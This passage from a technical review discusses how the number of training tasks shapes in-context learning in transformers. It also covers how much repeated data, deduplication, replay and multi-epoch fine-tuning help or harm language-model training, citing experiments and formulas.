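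With eight dimensions and up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method, which knows the list of tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it increasingly outperformed that method on new problems and eventually came close to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the change more precisely by giving models more prompts per task. This moved the models towards the memorising method when the number of tasks was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

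A smaller model's training curves changed in the same way at a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below the threshold, the model usually approached ridge regression early in training, then moved away as it learned the particular tasks. Above it, the model kept getting closer to ridge regression, even when the researchers trained it four times as long.

Models above the threshold would have had a lower training loss if they had used the memorising method. Similarly, networks in the corrected toy model of superposition switched to general features at dataset sizes where memorising still gave a lower training loss. In both cases, the solution a model learns depends on what training tends to find as well as on which solution fits the training data best.

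Lu and colleagues find a related transition in linear attention, but at k = d, where k is the number of tasks. Their measure is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plenty of pretraining data and no noise, it approaches

1 − k/d for k below d, and zero for k above d.

This happens because fewer than d tasks leave some directions in the space of possible weights unused, so the model learns nothing about how to respond to them. If k is half of d, half of a typical new task lies in those directions. Once the tasks cover every direction, the model can handle new combinations. The network with two blocks of softmax attention and MLPs also showed a transition near k = d, and its gap closed at slightly fewer tasks.

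In the transformers of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold was about 16,000 tasks for eight dimensions, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. It grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, as in the theory, but was about 2,000 times larger than the theoretical threshold.

Part of the difference comes from what the two models can memorise. One layer of linear attention has only about d² useful parameters and can't store a long list of separate tasks, so memorising, for this model, means ignoring unused directions. A larger transformer can learn the individual tasks. Consistent with this, making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold. The two studies also measure different things, since a small gap in error does not show that further training would move a model towards ridge regression.

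In other results, the practical requirement falls in between. Garg and colleagues found that in 20 dimensions, 1,000 different tasks (50 per dimension) were enough for some in-context learning, and 10,000 (500 per dimension) gave nearly the same error as unlimited tasks.

In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate. Weight decay also reduces double descent, but this transition is a different effect, a change in which method a model learns. Error on new tasks can fall throughout the transition without peaking.

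*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the linear theory to test tasks drawn from a different distribution than the training tasks. When the two distributions were poorly matched, however, adding training tasks could raise the test error, either over part of the range of task counts or throughout it. The paper's measure of the mismatch also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers.

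### When longer prompts make the model worse

Lu and colleagues found that even past the pretraining threshold, error sometimes reaches a minimum at a certain prompt length and then rises with more examples. They changed the length in pretraining and testing together, so the rise does not come from giving a model longer prompts than it trained on.

The table is calculated from their formula with r = 0.25 and ten times as many pretraining prompts as the threshold. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.25.

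| Examples per dimension | Error with d/2 tasks | Error with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.29 |

With d/2 tasks, the training data contain no signal in half of the directions. The summary s still varies a little in those directions because each prompt has a limited number of examples. Without regularisation, the model uses this small variation to fit the noise in its training answers. Longer prompts reduce the variation, so fitting the same noise takes larger weights. A new task has a full-sized component in those directions, which the weights magnify.

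The cause is therefore the same as at a least-squares peak, where a model extrapolates from directions that its data barely cover. But this error has no second descent. In the theory, it keeps growing as prompts get longer whenever the outputs are noisy, there are at most d tasks, and there are more tasks' worth of pretraining data than the model needs to detect the gap (here, k ≤ n/d).

Lu and colleagues call the unlimited growth in error a peculiarity of training with almost no regularisation. If the prompts become infinitely long before the penalty shrinks to zero, the error stays finite. Simulations with a tiny fixed penalty follow the growing curve, but a penalty that increased suitably with prompt length could prevent the growth. Lu and colleagues leave open whether such a penalty would make sense in practice.

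### From regression to language

Recent work has tested how much of the theory depends on linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) proves that, for inputs with no preferred direction, softmax attention with several heads arrives at the same method as trained linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that the two also follow increasingly similar paths during training as prompts get longer. Linear attention is therefore a reasonable stand-in for softmax attention in regression.

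Language models predict tokens from a fixed vocabulary, though, which is closer to classification than to regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer networks to classify points from labelled examples in the prompt. Linear attention learned to take one step of gradient descent. Softmax attention did better on difficult problems, and mostly learned a more flexible method in which nearby examples count for more and the step size depends on the prompt. This method has no fixed set of d weights to infer from the examples, so the regression results don't indicate whether a peak would occur, or where. Theoretical work now also covers classification (*In-context classification*, 2026) and nonlinear relationships (*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, 2026).

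Natural-language prompts are harder still to analyse, because a prompt with several translated sentences, for example, has no obvious number of unknowns to compare with the number of examples. Raventós and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining text, which does not divide neatly into countable tasks. Garg and colleagues leave open how far large language models learn from examples the way their regression model did.

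Ordinary text is noisy, which gives some reason to expect language models to learn regularised methods. These would lower or remove any peak in error as the number of examples grows. Researchers could test this by giving a language model numerical regression problems with a known number of weights, adding noise to the outputs, and increasing the number of examples past the number of weights. If error rose temporarily when the two numbers were close, but did not for the same prompts without noise, that would be evidence that the model had fitted the examples too closely.

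## What the results mean for choosing how much data to repeat

The share of repeated text in a corpus is a poor guide to how much the repetition will harm training. Loss barely changed when half of the tokens in Chai and Xiong's runs came from text shown twice. But repetition wasted a third of the compute used to train Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model, even though only a tenth of its tokens came from documents repeated about 155 times.

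To judge the risk, a team needs to know how many of its tokens come from documents that appear twice, ten times or a hundred times, and how large the model will be.

### Cheap or costly?

Some researchers consider repetition nearly harmless and others think it does hidden damage, largely because they measured different things. The best-known evidence that it does little harm is the 2023 finding that four passes over a corpus are almost as good as fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* that a scarce source can be repeated more when the rest of the training text is new. They trained models of 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures such as a little German with plentiful English. The best number of repeats rose with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20, and fell with model size. Larger models overfitted sooner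 but still reached a lower loss on the German text.

Sedova and colleagues judged each run by its loss on the scarce kind of text, so every repeat taught the model something about the kind of text it was tested on. Hernandez and colleagues, and Chudnovsky and colleagues, repeated a random sample of the general corpus and tested on general text. The text they repeated had no special value to offset the harm, and fresh text of the same kind was available. They also repeated it many more times than Sedova and colleagues did.

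Repeating a mathematics collection 20 times might improve a model's mathematics and slightly worsen its predictions elsewhere. A team that checks only its loss on mathematics would miss the second effect, and average test loss can understate it. In the 2022 experiment, repetition did far more harm to copying than to test loss. But the experiments that found the most harm didn't tune weight decay for repeated data, so they may overstate the harm for a team that does.

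### A billion good tokens in a trillion-token run

Suppose a team plans to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and has 1 billion tokens of good mathematical text. The table shows what happens if it uses that text 2, 10 or 100 times.

| Times shown | Tokens used | Share of the run | Value in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 billion | 0.2% | 1.97 billion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1% | 7.8 billion |
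| 100 | 100 billion | 10% | 16.4 billion |

The last column uses the decay formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The formula was fitted to runs that repeated the whole corpus, so it is only a rough guide to repeating a single source.

Showing a model the text twice looks safe. Li, Gu and colleagues showed models mathematical documents up to four times, at a similar number of tokens per parameter, and loss on other kinds of text hardly changed.

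Repeating the data ten times is probably a good choice if the team cares about mathematics. Two smaller experiments used almost the same proportions. Sedova and colleagues trained a 539-million-parameter model with a pool of 50 million German tokens, and the best mixture was 1.9% German. If that figure is for the full run of about 54 billion tokens, the model saw the pool about 20 times. Kotha and Liang (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, 2026) put 4 million tokens of specialised text at the end of a 4-billion-token run, and could repeat it up to 32 times before their models overfitted. Ten is below both figures, which leaves some margin for the larger model. There is little direct evidence about whether repeated data at a 1% share harms performance on other text, because Hernandez and colleagues found their results at that share too noisy to use.

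Repeating the data 100 times is hard to justify. By the decay formula, the team would use 100 billion tokens for the benefit of about 16 billion, wasting 8% of the run, and the formula assumes that surplus repeats are useless but harmless. This is also the only row with the 10% share that Chudnovsky and colleagues studied. For 10 billion parameters, their 2026 formula puts the worst repeat count at about 6, while the 2022 formulas give a damage band of roughly 11 to 510. The 2026 formula is extrapolated to a model 29 times larger than any in its experiment, and the 2022 formulas to one about ten times larger, so neither can establish how much harm 100 repeats would do. The 2026 formula also shouldn't be applied to the first two rows, because it assumes a 10% share at every repeat count.

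Sedova and colleagues offer a formula made for this kind of decision. If h is the scarce source's share of D training tokens, the amount of effective data is

D_eff = (1 − h) · D + τ · D_T,

where D_T is the value of the repeated source after decay and τ is the value of one of its tokens relative to a generic one. The predicted loss on the scarce kind of text is

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh,

with E, A, α, τ, γ and the rate of decay all fitted to experiments. The team would choose the h that gives the lowest loss.

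The formula is useful for a first guess, but for a fixed h, effective data only grows as training continues, so the formula can't produce the rise in loss that Sedova and colleagues saw when they trained too long on a small pool. In their tests, following its recommendation wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture. A version that covers several model sizes explained 65% of the variation in German loss on a larger model than those used to fit it, only slightly more than the 59% explained by a formula that ignores repetition.

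A scaled-down trial would be better evidence. The team could train 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating a random 100 million tokens of the mathematical text 5, 10, 20 or 40 times. This keeps the proportions of the full run. The team should measure loss on both mathematics and other text, then choose a repeat count for the full run no higher than the best one in the trial, since the best count fell as models grew.

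### Repeat the best text or accept worse text?

Most teams can get more text by lowering their standards, so the alternative to repeating good text is often new text of lower quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared the two options using a large web corpus called RefinedWeb and DCLM-baseline, a filtered version that keeps the 10% of documents a quality classifier scores highest. Ten passes over the filtered text gave better results on 22 benchmark tasks than one pass over the larger corpus, at several compute budgets.

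The result depended on stronger weight decay. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 after one pass over enough filtered text to fill the run. After ten passes over a tenth of that text, it scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. Doubling the weight decay therefore recovered about half of the drop caused by repetition, and the benefit of higher-quality text was larger than the drop that remained.

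Sedova and colleagues found that widening a quality filter from the top 1% of documents to roughly the top 10% lowered the best loss from 2.80 to 2.33 after 30 billion training tokens. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so even if it supplied just a tenth of the training data, the model would have seen each document about 115 times. This result seems to contradict the earlier study, but the two are compatible if ten repeats of good text are better than new text of lower quality and a hundred repeats are not. The choice also depends on the length of the run, because the narrower of two filters did better up to about 5 billion tokens and the wider one after that.

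A team can repeat some documents in a source more than others. Fang and colleagues tried setting the number of copies by each document's quality score. When good text was plentiful, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked best. When good text was scarce, giving better documents more copies, up to five, did slightly better than the alternatives. The differences were around one point on the 22-task average, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of whole datasets.

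### Which duplicates to remove

Accidental repetition is a separate problem, because nobody chose which documents to repeat. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues argued in 2021 that removing duplicates improves language models. Fang and colleagues describe the resulting standard practice as removing duplicates across the whole corpus and then training for one pass.

Their own results complicate that advice. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, chosen in different ways from DCLM-baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contains many duplicates. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

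| How they chose the text | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first method left many copies in the training text and gave the worst result. But removing duplicates before sampling was worse than sampling directly. Such a small random sample contains few documents twice, but it is more likely to include those with many copies in the full corpus, which were apparently better than average. The last method kept only these and did well, even though it discarded over 96% of the documents. The number of copies on the web is useful information about quality, so a team should record it before removing the copies.

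Duplicates also become more common as a corpus grows. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-baseline from 20 times as much web data, the proportion of near-duplicates rose from 33% to 83%. A small trial that samples at random from such a corpus will contain few repeats, so it won't show how repetition affects the full run.

Software that matches shared phrases misses translations and thorough paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether such texts act as repeats in training. They altered or translated 1,000 documents and calculated each text's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English document's was. In more capable models, it was clearly closer.

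They express the consequence with a formula for the number of documents that give the model independent information. If a corpus has n documents with K distinct meanings, and ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, the effective number is about

n / (1 + ρ · n/K).

Suppose each meaning appears in ten documents on average. The corpus is then worth half its nominal size for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, and a sixth for a stronger model with ρ = 0.5.

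Larger models also train on larger corpora, where similar texts are more common. Kazdan and colleagues compared about 190 million educational web pages. Beyond roughly 10 million pages, the similarity between each page and its nearest neighbour rose faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a corpus written by language models, this began at about a tenth of that size. A team that has a model rewrite its best text to avoid repetition should therefore check that the new versions differ in more than wording.

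Whether similar gradients lead to worse models is less certain. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise shared meaning, so they used exact copies as a worst case. With a fixed pool of documents, small models followed the normal trend, while larger ones fell increasingly behind it. This is partly due to the experiment's design, since the larger models trained on more tokens and so saw each document more often. But a formula based only on the number of repeats underestimated the damage in the worst case, which suggests that model size also matters. Real paraphrases may do much less harm than exact copies, or even help.

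### Mixing general text into fine-tuning

A team that fine-tunes a model must choose how often to repeat the specialised data and whether to mix in other data. Kotha and Liang studied this with models of 150 million parameters and 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In fine-tuning, loss on new text of the same kind fell for up to 64 repeats and then rose. When the specialised text came at the end of a single training schedule, loss fell for only up to 32 repeats.

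They then mixed fresh general web text into fine-tuning, which they call replay. Developers normally do this to stop a model from losing its general abilities, but it also lowered loss on the specialised text. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much specialised text to reach the same loss. The benefit was smallest for code, and replay stopped helping with code when three quarters of the specialised text had already appeared in pretraining.

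One of their explanations comes from double descent. They fitted a linear regression with 400 weights to a large pretraining set, then corrected the fit with a small set of noisy fine-tuning points. With fewer than 400 points, the correction could fit the noise so closely that the model did worse than random guessing. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning step reduced this error. A well-tuned ridge penalty worked better still in the regression, but changing the weight decay of the language models made little difference, so the analogy is incomplete.

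Replay also helped in more realistic tests with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, improving web-navigation accuracy by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay added training steps in these tests, so the improvements required extra compute.

### Many epochs in fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for heavy repetition comes from teaching models to reason step by step. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, which for reasoning can be thousands of tokens long. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on different numbers of examples while keeping the number of updates fixed. Training for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat training for one epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on tests of mathematics and science.

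By 32 epochs, the models had fitted their training data almost exactly, and their top prediction was correct for every token in a sample of the training responses. The 400 examples contained at most 4 million tokens, less than 0.1% of what the model could store by the usual capacity estimate. Loss on held-out responses rose substantially, as it does when pretraining runs for too many epochs, but test accuracy improved.

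Much of this improvement may come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch completed only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Average accuracy rose less, from 17% to 39%. Training on examples with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on examples with correct ones. Both results suggest that the examples taught the models how to use abilities they already had. Kopiczko and colleagues offer this as one interpretation but leave the cause open. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies that support this interpretation and another in which models solved new problems by combining skills they had learned.

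This explains much of the difference from pretraining, where a model must learn its knowledge and abilities from the text and researchers usually judge it by how well it predicts new text. Heavy repetition seems less useful when fine-tuning has to teach new facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events. When these documents made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed only to memorise the wording. The researchers therefore used 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, and the models also got better at answering questions about the events. Varied documents taught the facts better than concise lists of facts did.

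Even for reasoning, more data still helps when a team has enough compute to repeat it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,500 examples for eight epochs, and it scored 61.7% on a mathematics competition. One pass over 20,000 examples, with the same number of updates and the same batch size, gave 48.0%. Eight passes over the 20,000 gave 66.0% but took eight times as much compute. They saw clear overfitting mainly when they combined 16 epochs with a high learning rate that never fell.

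Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until the model predicts its training responses almost perfectly. That rule worked for their 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy then levelled off. But a 4-billion-parameter model reached its highest accuracy, 29%, after eight epochs, when it still got 4% of the training tokens wrong. Its accuracy fell to 12% by 128 epochs. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models that memorise too much can keep good scores on familiar tests while becoming less robust on others. A team would do better to choose the number of epochs by testing complete answers to new problems, including some unlike those in the training set.
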